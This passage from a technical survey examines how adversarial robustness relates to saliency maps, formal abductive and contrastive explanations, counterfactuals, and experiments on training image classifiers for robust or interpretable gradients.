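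The choice of loss limits the theorem even more. The penalty only determines which function is selected among those that tie for the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy is strictly convex, and the theorem assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in the domain, so at most one function can attain the minimum and the penalty has no effect. With the absolute loss |f − y|, ties occur only where both labels are equally likely, as in the central region of the toy square, and this is rarely true of photographs. For real networks, the penalty would therefore have to produce sparse maps at a nonzero budget, where it is traded off against the fit to the training data. That is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

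The measurements do support the role of the norm. Lunk and colleagues use Hoyer sparsity,

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1),

which is 1 for a vector with one nonzero entry, such as (2, 0, 0, 0), and 0 for one with entries of equal magnitude, such as (1, 1, 1, 1). They trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave gradients with a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20 and the total-variation objective to 0.22. For comparison, a vector of independent Gaussian noise scores about 0.21. The change is real, but gradients at that level are sparse only relative to those of the ordinary network.

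In deeper networks (an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet), the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients rose with the ℓ∞ budget used in training. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, and most were just very small. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial training also reduced the ℓ1 norm of the gradients but left their Hoyer sparsity about the same or slightly lower. This fits the dual-norm account and is evidence against the idea that every kind of robust training makes saliency maps sparse.

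### Robustness away from the data

Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so almost any random change to a photograph produces an image that is no longer natural. The training labels do not determine how the network should respond to such an image. The positive-density assumption of Lunk and colleagues excludes this situation, but Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) base their account on this situation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They aim to explain perceptual alignment rather than sparsity.

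"Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?" assumes that the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. At each image, some directions run along the surface (on-manifold) and the rest point away from it (off-manifold). The paper calls a network off-manifold robust if the squared change in output from random off-manifold noise is only a small fraction ρ₁ of the squared change from random noise in all directions. The network's gradient is on-manifold if only a small fraction ρ₂ of its squared length points off the surface. The first theorem shows that ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal in the limit of small Gaussian noise.

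The proof uses the fact that small noise u changes the output by about ∇f·u. The average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖₂², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part, and σ² cancels in the ratio. For example, if the manifold runs along the first axis and the gradient is (4, 3), the off-manifold share is 9/25, or 36%, by either definition. The theorem applies to any differentiable function, but it concerns random noise and relative sensitivity, so it has little direct bearing on worst-case attacks.

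The second theorem is about the best possible classifier, the one that knows the true probability of each label. Srinivas and colleagues assume that a mask splits each image into signal pixels, which carry information about the label, and distractor pixels, which are statistically independent of it. The gradient of the log-probability of label i is

∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x)·∇log p(x | j).

On the distractor pixels, the gradient ∇log p(x | j) is the same for every label j. Since the probabilities sum to one, the two terms in the ideal classifier's gradient cancel, and the gradient is zero there. For a photograph of a dog on grass, if the grass is unrelated to the label, the saliency map would mark the dog and leave the grass blank. Many tasks don't separate into relevant pixels and distractors this way. Plain MNIST has no distractor to mask, and when there are many varied classes, the background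 is a clue to the label.

Applying these theorems to real networks relies on two hypotheses: that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies on the signal part of the manifold, and that robust training makes networks off-manifold robust. In support of the second, Srinivas and colleagues point out that shrinking the gradient along the manifold makes the data harder to fit, while shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't reduce training accuracy. Training with a gradient penalty should therefore shrink the off-manifold part first. This can be proved for a linear model with weight decay, because the optimal weights lie in the span of the training data and so ignore every perpendicular direction, but they have no proof for deep networks.

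Their experiments showed the predicted order. They estimated the manifold of CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each network's gradients with the score of a diffusion model, which is the direction in which this image generator would change a picture to make it more likely. Perceptual alignment by this measure peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined.

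Some of these networks were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets, and Lunk and colleagues found that this kind of training did not raise Hoyer sparsity. So a map can become more recognisable without becoming sparser, which means that an explanation of sparsity does not account for recognisability.

### Faithfulness

Robustness alone cannot guarantee anything about the usual saliency map, which is the gradient of a single logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows why by adding the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, as do the loss gradient and the robust accuracy. But every logit's saliency map changes by ∇g(x). For example, if g(x) = v·x and v is a picture of a face, that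 face is added to every map.

The proofs above mostly avoid this problem. Etmann and colleagues can use the gap between two logits, where g cancels, and the second theorem of Srinivas and colleagues uses log-probabilities. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues covers a two-class network with one output, which has no common shift to add, but their saliency maps for networks with many labels use single-logit gradients. Srinivas and colleagues measure perceptual alignment with single-logit gradients on ImageNet and with the sum of all the logit gradients on CIFAR-10, and a common shift changes both.

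Training does not normally add faces to logit gradients, so their structure must come from something else. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also implicitly model what images of each class look like. If so, a recognisable saliency map of a dog may mostly reflect what dogs look like, and only partly how the network tells dogs from cats.

Even when g plays no role, a large gradient can mark the wrong place. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one with a digit that decides the label and one with a fixed pattern that carries no information. The digit is at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. For a simplified version of this dataset, they prove that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks with one hidden layer highlight both positions in the infinite-width limit, including the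 uninformative one. The gradient at one image thus also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, but the proof covers only ordinary training.

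## Proofs linking explanations to adversarial examples

Researchers in formal explainability explain a network's decision with a set of input features that, if held fixed, guarantee the same answer however the rest of the input changes. A saliency map doesn't give this guarantee for the pixels it highlights. To test a set of features, researchers hold it fixed and search for a changed input that gets a different answer. An attacker runs the same search, so the link between these explanations and adversarial examples is part of the definitions.

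Papers in this area usually call an input within the allowed range an adversarial example if it changes the network's answer, even if the correct answer changes too. This looser definition rarely makes a difference when the allowed range is small, but it matters for counterfactual explanations.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the standard definitions. Let κ be a classifier, v an input and c = κ(v) its answer. A set X of features is sufficient for the answer if

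for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no feature to spare, so that taking out any one of them makes it insufficient. It answers the question "why this answer?". A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not another answer?". It is a set Y of features for which

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c,

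again with no feature to spare. Changing the features in Y can change the answer while everything else stays the same.

The rule "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", where each feature is 0 or 1, gives the answer 1 for the input (1, 1, 1). If features 1 and 2 keep their values, the answer stays 1 whatever the value of feature 3. Neither feature is enough alone, so {1, 2} is an abductive explanation. By symmetry, {1, 3} is another. Setting feature 1 to 0 changes the answer, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Changing only feature 2 or only feature 3 has no effect, but setting both to 0 changes the answer, so {2, 3} is the other contrastive explanation.

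Each family determines the other. A hitting set of a family contains at least one element from every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave it missing some set in the family. A set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A set that hits both of those must contain either feature 1 or both 2 and 3, so their minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2, 3}, the original family.

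Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this holds for any classifier that can be written in first-order logic. They derived it from Reiter's 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty systems. If the features in X stay fixed and the rest are free, the classifier's answer can change exactly when the free features include a whole contrastive explanation. X is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The same argument works with the roles of sufficient and contrastive explanations swapped.

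The duality implies that if changing one feature alone can flip the answer, every abductive explanation must contain that feature. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) connects this to one-pixel attacks, which change a single pixel of an image. Any pixel that such an attack can exploit belongs to every abductive explanation of the image.

### The global result of 2019

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a duality between absolute explanations and counterexamples. An absolute explanation of an answer c is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees c, whatever the input's other values. A counterexample to c is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other answer. Every absolute explanation of c conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would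 contain both sets of values, and the classifier would have to give it two answers.

For the rule above, the absolute explanations of the answer 1 are (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1) and (x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1), and the counterexamples are (x₁ = 0) and (x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0). They involve the same features as the local explanations at (1, 1, 1), so the two results are easy to confuse. The difference is visible with the rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1". At the input (1, 0), changing either feature flips the answer, so the local contrastive explanations, which list the features to change from the current input, are {1} and {2}. The counterexamples, which list values that force another answer at any input that has them, are (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0) and (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1). Both need two features because no single value forces the answer 0.

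To turn a counterexample into an adversarial example, Ignatiev and colleagues choose the counterexample closest to the input and copy the remaining features from the input. They demonstrated this on small networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s in black-and-white images, with all pixels fixed except those in a small patch. For one 5 with a 20-pixel patch, they found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel, and, as the theorem then predicts, one counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white. Filling the patch with white made the network classify the image as a 6. Because they picked a patch that should be crucial to the decision and fixed every other pixel, the demonstration illustrates the theorem but shows little about how fragile the network is.

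### Computing explanations with a robustness checker

Neither duality includes a perturbation budget. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds one by considering only inputs x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε. A set X of features is then sufficient if no adversarial example within the budget leaves the features in X unchanged. The local duality still holds, by the same argument as before. The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation.

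Verification tools for neural networks can compute abductive explanations because they can determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation bound.

1. Freeze every feature at its original value.
2. Free the next feature on the list.
3. Run the checker to see whether an adversarial example now exists within ε.
4. If one exists, freeze the feature again and keep it in the explanation. Otherwise, leave it free for good.
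5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn. The features still frozen are the explanation.

The rule "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1), and each feature can switch between 0 and 1. Freeing feature 1 allows (0, 1, 1), which changes the output, so feature 1 stays frozen. Freeing feature 2 allows only one new input, (1, 0, 1), which doesn't change the output, so feature 2 stays free. Freeing feature 3 as well allows (1, 0, 0), which changes the output, so feature 3 stays frozen. The result is the set of frozen features, {1, 3}. Trying feature 3 before feature 2 would have given {1, 2}.

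The checker must be able to hold chosen features fixed, must find an adversarial example whenever one exists, and must never report a false one. A gradient attack such as PGD can miss an adversarial example, and the procedure would then free a feature that the explanation needs and lose the guarantee. When a verifier times out, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature, as if the verifier had found an adversarial example. The resulting set is still sufficient, though it may contain unnecessary features.

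Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already run this loop in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), using general-purpose constraint solvers and one call per feature. They also showed how to find the smallest possible explanation, but this can take exponentially many calls. The order of the features therefore matters in practice, since one order may lead to a much larger explanation than another.

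### Cost

Each call to a complete checker may be very slow, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Earlier exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva tested their method on 45 networks from the ACAS Xu family, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs, five possible answers and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. They used the Marabou verifier to compute explanations for three random inputs per network, with budgets of 0.05 and 0.1.

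An explanation took only five calls to the checker, but the total time ranged from 1.5 seconds to 17,220 seconds (nearly five hours). Each call had a time limit of 4,800 seconds. At the larger budget, 29 of the 135 runs reached this limit at least once. In 16 of those, the checker had timed out on every feature in the reported explanation. The networks may well have been robust at those inputs, in which case the correct explanation is the empty set.

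Bassan and Katz explained digit classifiers with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, letting pixels outside the explanation take any value. They used the duality to estimate how far an explanation is from the smallest one. An explanation must include every pixel that can flip the answer alone and at least one pixel from every pair that can flip it together. For the three-feature rule, {1} and {2, 3} give a lower bound of 2, which is the size of the smallest explanation. On MNIST, after an hour per image, their explanations were on average 1.61 times the lower bound. They used the 100 images on which the network was least confident, which tend to have larger explanations.

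Attacks can also speed up the search directly. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, a 2021 paper about language classifiers, looks for the smallest explanation by building hitting sets. It generates batches of attacks that change few features. Each successful attack supplies a small set of features, at least one of which the explanation must include, and avoids a call to the checker.

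*FAME* (formal abstract minimal explanations), by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), avoids most of the exact calls. Testing features one at a time doesn't show which ones are safe to free together. In the three-feature rule, freeing either feature 2 or feature 3 alone is harmless, but freeing both lets the answer change. FAME therefore uses linear bounds on the network to test a whole batch of features together. For each rival label, the bounds give a baseline value for the rival's score minus the winner's, and a worst-case contribution from each feature. If the baseline plus the batch's contributions stays below zero for every rival, all the features in the batch can be free at once.

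In the earlier linear model, the score is 1.5 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. Within that budget, the three features can lower the score by at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. The second and third can vary together without changing the answer, since they lower the score by at most 0.75. If the first varies too, the total reaches 1.75, which could flip the answer. Fixing the first feature is therefore enough to guarantee the answer, and that feature is one of the two abductive explanations already found for this model.

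With many labels, choosing the largest safe batch of features becomes a hard packing problem, so FAME picks features greedily. It then limits how many more features may change at once, which tightens the bounds, and repeats the selection. Because the bounds are conservative, the final set is sufficient, but it may not be minimal, since the bounds can be too loose to identify every irrelevant feature.

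Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an exact method that uses Marabou. They used a budget of 0.05 on MNIST digits and 0.01 on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs.

| Network | VERIX+: features kept | VERIX+: seconds | FAME: features kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
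| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and kept fewer features on three of them. An explanation that isn't guaranteed to be minimal can still be smaller than a minimal one, because a classifier can have minimal explanations of very different sizes. VERIX+ stops at whichever one its search order reaches.

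FAME also produced explanations for a small, adversarially trained residual network on CIFAR-10, where VERIX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed about 476 in an average of 32 minutes. Formal explanations can now be computed for networks with skip connections, but this one has only two residual blocks, and the evidence doesn't extend to networks of the size that companies deploy.

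### Size

A guarantee is of little use if the explanation is too large for a reader to understand. FAME's explanations for the fully connected digit network contain 225 of 784 pixels on average. For the residual network, Boumazouza and colleagues report that the full pipeline cleared about 241 pixels on average, which leaves 783 in the explanation, or about three quarters of the image. The repeated version alone cleared 476, even though the extra steps in the full pipeline can only clear more pixels. The two averages may cover different sets of images. With either figure, the explanation contains more than half of the image's pixels.

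An explanation may be large because the bounds failed to clear pixels that don't matter, which a better verifier would fix. It may also be large because the network depends on hundreds of pixels, and freeing any more of them would admit an adversarial example. In that case, a small explanation would be wrong, and the large size is evidence of fragility. The first cause is minor for the digit network, since a final run of VERIX+ reduced the average size only from 225.1 to 224.4. Nobody has been able to run the exact check on the residual network.

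Bassan and Katz group neighbouring pixels into regions, called bundles, and keep or free each bundle as a whole. None of their runs on bundles exceeded the one-hour limit. The explanations contained more pixels than necessary but looked simpler in the paper's examples. Every bundle explanation is still guaranteed to be a sufficient set of pixels, but it is less precise about which pixels in a bundle matter.

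### Dependence on the range of perturbations

An abductive explanation applies to a range of inputs, and changing the range can change the explanation completely. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) makes the range explicit by stating a separate interval for every feature. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features, where the output is 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. They explain the input (1, 1, 1) under an ℓ1 budget of 1 and with no limit. Working through the other budgets gives three cases.

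| ℓ1 budget | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | None | The empty set |
| Above 0.5 and up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| Above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

When the perturbation budget is small enough that no adversarial example exists, the prediction holds without fixing any feature, so the explanation is empty. An empty explanation is therefore a proof of robustness within that budget. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) treats this as a special case of the duality. In its collision-avoidance experiments, the explanation was empty for 63 of the 135 inputs at ε = 0.05 and for 30 at ε = 0.1.

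A smaller budget doesn't always give a smaller explanation. For one input, the reported explanation had two features at 0.1 and four at 0.05. This can happen when the smaller budget allows the procedure to free an early feature that would have been almost enough to guarantee the answer by itself. The procedure then has to keep several others. Another row in the same tables must contain an error. It lists an empty explanation at 0.1 and one with two features at 0.05, but an empty explanation at 0.1 means the network has no adversarial example within that distance, so the explanation at 0.05 should be empty too.

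This dependence is a serious objection only when a report of the explanation omits the range. Two abductive explanations of one decision under different budgets don't contradict each other, since they cover different ranges. A harder problem is that the usual ranges are boxes or balls around the input, and most points in them are not natural images. A pixel may be in the explanation only because of an input that no camera would produce. Including such inputs is appropriate if an attacker can feed the network any pixel values, but too strict for studying how the network treats ordinary photographs. Marques-Silva describes work on restricting the range to inputs that can occur.

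### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. If a bank's model refuses a loan, a counterfactual tells the applicant what would have led to approval. The usual way to find one is to minimise over x′

d(x, x′) + λ·L(θ, x′, y′),

where d is a distance, y′ is the desired answer and λ sets how strongly the search insists on it. Apart from the placement of the weight, this is the formula that Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples in 2013.

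For a linear score the solutions coincide exactly. Suppose the model approves applicants with a positive score w·x, where w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the features are income, debt and years in the current job, each on a standardised scale. An applicant at (−0.5, 1, 1) has a score of −1.5. With squared distance as d and the squared gap to the boundary as the loss, the search minimises ‖δ‖² + λ(w·δ − 1.5)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

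δ = 1.5λ / (1 + 5.25λ) · w,

which approaches 0.286·w = (0.57, −0.29, 0.14) as λ grows. This is also the smallest ℓ2 attack on the model. The advice to the applicant and the instructions for an attacker are the same three numbers.

One conclusion is that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically the same and differ only in whether people can understand them. A loan applicant can understand "more income and less debt", but no one can interpret a list of 784 small pixel changes. On this view, a counterfactual search on an image network produces adversarial examples because individual pixels have no meaning, and a better optimiser would not change this.

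Others distinguish the two by whether the network's new answer is correct. An adversarial example has to make the network wrong, while a counterfactual only has to change its answer. If the applicant really earns more and owes less, approval may be the right decision, in which case the changed input is not adversarial. If the applicant only enters false figures on the form, the model receives the same input and makes a mistake. No calculation on the model alone can therefore separate the two cases. This account seems better because it explains why the same formula serves both purposes and what the formula is missing.

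Researchers can also compare the algorithms instead of the definitions. The linear calculation shows that two methods with different names can return the same point. In deep networks they can return different points, especially when a counterfactual method restricts its search to plausible inputs, such as images that a generative model can produce. Without such a restriction, nothing prevents the method from returning an adversarial example and presenting it as advice.

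If a network is robust within a budget ε, a counterfactual must change the input by at least ε to flip the network's answer. Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradients of moderately robust networks point towards more natural images, so a search that follows them will tend to alter the object instead of adding noise. Neither fact guarantees a meaningful counterfactual, since a change can exceed the budget and still be noise.

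Robust networks can also supply the distance d. A robust perceptual geodesic is the shortest path between two images when length is measured by change in a robust network's internal features instead of in the pixels. The aim is to make steps along the path match changes that a person would notice. The resulting counterfactual depends on both the network that makes the decision and the network that measures the distance, so part of what it shows may come from the second.

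For a fragile network, the smallest change that would have altered the decision is an invisible pattern of pixels. A counterfactual method that requires plausible changes rules out such patterns and returns a larger, more sensible change. That change helps a person who wants a different outcome, but a developer who relied on it would conclude that the network responds to sensible features and would miss the weakness an attacker can use.

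## Training experiments on robustness and explanation quality

Most proofs about gradients apply to linear models, shallow networks or idealised classifiers. To test the link between robustness and explanation quality in larger networks, researchers train for one and then measure the other. Robust training reliably changes gradient maps. It is much less certain that training for better explanations makes a network robust, because most methods that attempt it also smooth the network or use adversarial examples, either of which could increase robustness by itself.

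### Recognisable gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of individual images, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object.

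Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets far beyond those used in training. On the reduced ImageNet, they trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 and attacked with 0.25, fifty times as much. Attacking an ordinary network produced a noisy copy of the photograph, while attacking a robust network often produced something that looked like a member of another class. The evidence consists of pictures, and the researchers described the gradient experiments as only exploratory.

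In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) studied the activations just before the final scores, which serve as the network's representation R(x) of an image x. They inverted R by starting from noise or an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels to produce an image x′ that minimises ‖R(x′) − R(x)‖. The result usually looked like x when the network was robust, but with an ordinary network x′ could match the representation of x without looking like it. Feature visualisation was also simpler with robust networks, since plain gradient ascent on one activation gave recognisable patterns without the extra penalties that ordinary networks need.

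Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed in 2020 that claims about robust networks and human perception still rested mostly on visualisations. Srinivas and colleagues later measured perceptual alignment on CIFAR-10 and found that it peaked at intermediate robustness with all three robust training objectives they tried. More robustness therefore does not always improve how the gradient looks.

### Removing pixels and retraining

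Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether clearer gradients also describe the network more accurately. They used remove and retrain (ROAR), which ranks the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new network should be much less accurate. The companion procedure, keep and retrain (KAR), replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good ranking should reduce accuracy only slightly.

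Kim and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three networks at each level, and scored each ranking by how far its accuracy curve lay from that of a random ranking. Rankings from networks trained against stronger attacks generally scored higher, both for the loss gradient and for gradient × input. This did not hold for the loss gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR.

This result shows that robust gradients identify informative pixels, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness to the original network, because the drop in accuracy is measured on a newly trained one. If a ranking places the object's pixels first, removing them will hurt almost any new classifier, whether or not the original relied on the object.

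In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used a generative model to estimate how far adversarial examples lie from natural images. Adversarial examples made for robust networks lay closer, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still. They conjectured that ordinary training leaves the decision boundary tilted along directions where the data hardly vary, so that a short step across it leaves the region of natural images. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, adversarial training removed the tilt. Later work on off-manifold robustness developed a similar idea.

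### Object boxes and confidence

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) reports the largest comparison. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks: ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, plus two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses a mix of clean and adversarial images. For each architecture, they used 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly, excluding images in which the object filled more than half the frame.

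Two of their measures compare a map with a box that a person drew around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. The localisation measure draws a second box from the map and checks whether the overlap of the two boxes exceeds half of their combined area. Robust networks did significantly better on both measures with the three gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP), which produced the noisiest maps. They did no better with Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, or methods that hide parts of the image, such as LIME. Averaged over ordinary and robust networks, Grad-CAM reached 62% on localisation, against 47% for the plain gradient.

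Box measures assume that the network's evidence lies on the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will fail the pointing game and an inaccurate map that marks the boat will pass.

Nourelahi and colleagues also used two measures that depend on the network's confidence. Deletion blanks out the highest-ranked pixels step by step and records the area under the falling probability curve, so a smaller area is better. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image and records the area under the probability curve, so a larger area is better. Robust networks scored better in every comparison on deletion and worse in every one on insertion.

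Robust networks score better on deletion because they are less confident. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. If their maps are equally good, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero once half the pixels are gone, the areas under the two lines are 0.22 and 0.14. A smaller area counts as better, so the robust network gets the better score. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using deletion or insertion to compare networks whose confidence differs, which rules out most comparisons between robust and ordinary networks.

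Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, outlined the objects in 1,200 photographs by hand. They then divided the average attribution on the object by the average attribution on the background. This ratio was higher after PGD training for five of six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM. The exception was guided backpropagation, which is consistent with its weak response to changes in a network's weights. Moayeri and colleagues found adversarially trained networks relatively more sensitive to the background, which appears to contradict this result. Santos and colleagues question the statistical significance of that finding, but the disagreement is unresolved.

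### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Nourelahi and colleagues found that robust training made every architecture they studied less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. Their seven-step PGD attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, reduced the accuracy of each ordinarily trained network to less than 1%.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
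|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 39.8% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 50.9% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 56.3% | 36.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 66.1% | 41.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 50.4% | 29.7% |

The two AdvProp networks seem to avoid the trade-off, with accuracy of about 77% on clean images and 69% to 74% under attack. Their accuracy under attack is about twice that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. A seven-step attack is weak evidence for such a high figure, and Nourelahi and colleagues did not check it with a stronger attack. On the box measures, the AdvProp networks scored between the ordinary and robust versions.

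Tsipras and colleagues prove that a robust classifier must lose some accuracy on certain data. In their example, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each correlate only slightly with the label, but their average predicts it almost perfectly. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in at most 1% of cases, while the strong feature is wrong in 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those. An attacker can shift every weak feature slightly so that their average predicts the wrong label. The classifier will then be right at most a fifth of the time in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is correct, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The conflict between accuracy and robustness can therefore come from the data rather than from poor training, but the theorem doesn't establish that photographs have this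 structure.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, explanation quality, as measured by ROAR and KAR, also fell almost steadily as test accuracy rose, with the same exception as before. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. Later results on a small photograph collection, described below, show that this benefit is not general.

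### Penalising and steering the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to have small input gradients. They minimised

L(θ, x, y) + λ·‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₂²,

a form of double backpropagation. The networks withstood the fast gradient sign method better, along with an attack that uses a saliency map to choose which pixels to change. Their gradients also looked more sensible to people. These tests predate AutoAttack, the usual standard since 2020, which combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradients.

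Later results for the penalty are mixed. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on eight sets of photographs, with ten-step PGD and a budget of 0.02. It raised accuracy under attack from 39% to 72% on one set and from 10% to 42% on another. On the other six, the change ranged from a 5-point gain to a 9-point loss. On one of those six, clean accuracy dropped from 79% to 46%, which may reflect poor tuning of the baseline.

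A penalty on size says nothing about what the gradient should look like. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, added a target map I(x) and minimised

L(θ, x, y) − λ₁·cos(∇ₓz_y, I(x)) + λ₂·‖∇ₓz_y‖₂,

where z_y is the score of the correct label. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target. They took the targets from an adversarially trained network using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and set the small values to zero.

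The controls are the most useful part of the study. One network trained with only a size penalty. Others used targets from an ordinary network, or the robust network's targets with the pixels randomly shuffled. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 80/255 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Size penalty on all scores | 85.4% | 59.0% | 2.5% |
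| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 1.8% |
| Shuffled targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 58.2% | 1.9% |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2, ε = 80/255) | 90.3% | 75.1% | 25.4% |

Shuffled targets gave about nine-tenths of the improvement that intact ones gave against the ℓ2 attack, so the content of the map hardly mattered there. It mattered much more against the ℓ∞ attack, where only the intact targets helped noticeably. Adversarial training was better than all of these methods against both attacks and kept more clean accuracy. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues beat adversarial training in one setting, an ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 on networks trained for ℓ2, but only by 11.5% to 10.9%.

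The intact targets contain information from a network that was already robust. Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy that network, because SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than plain gradients. But averaging over noise may just give a better estimate of what the robust network responds to. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't a practical defence, because it first needs an adversarially trained network.

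A network could also use the common shift that Srinivas and Fleuret described to satisfy the alignment term, matching the target map without becoming any more robust. The improvement from intact targets suggests that training did not rely entirely on the shift.

### Aligned gradients without a robust teacher

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the need for a robust network. Their loss is

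L(θ, x, y) + λ·Σₖ (1 − cos(∇ₓzₖ, g(x, k))),

with a target g(x, k) for every label k. The loophole in the single-score version is much narrower here, because one common function cannot match a different target for each label. The loss also has no term for the size of the gradient.

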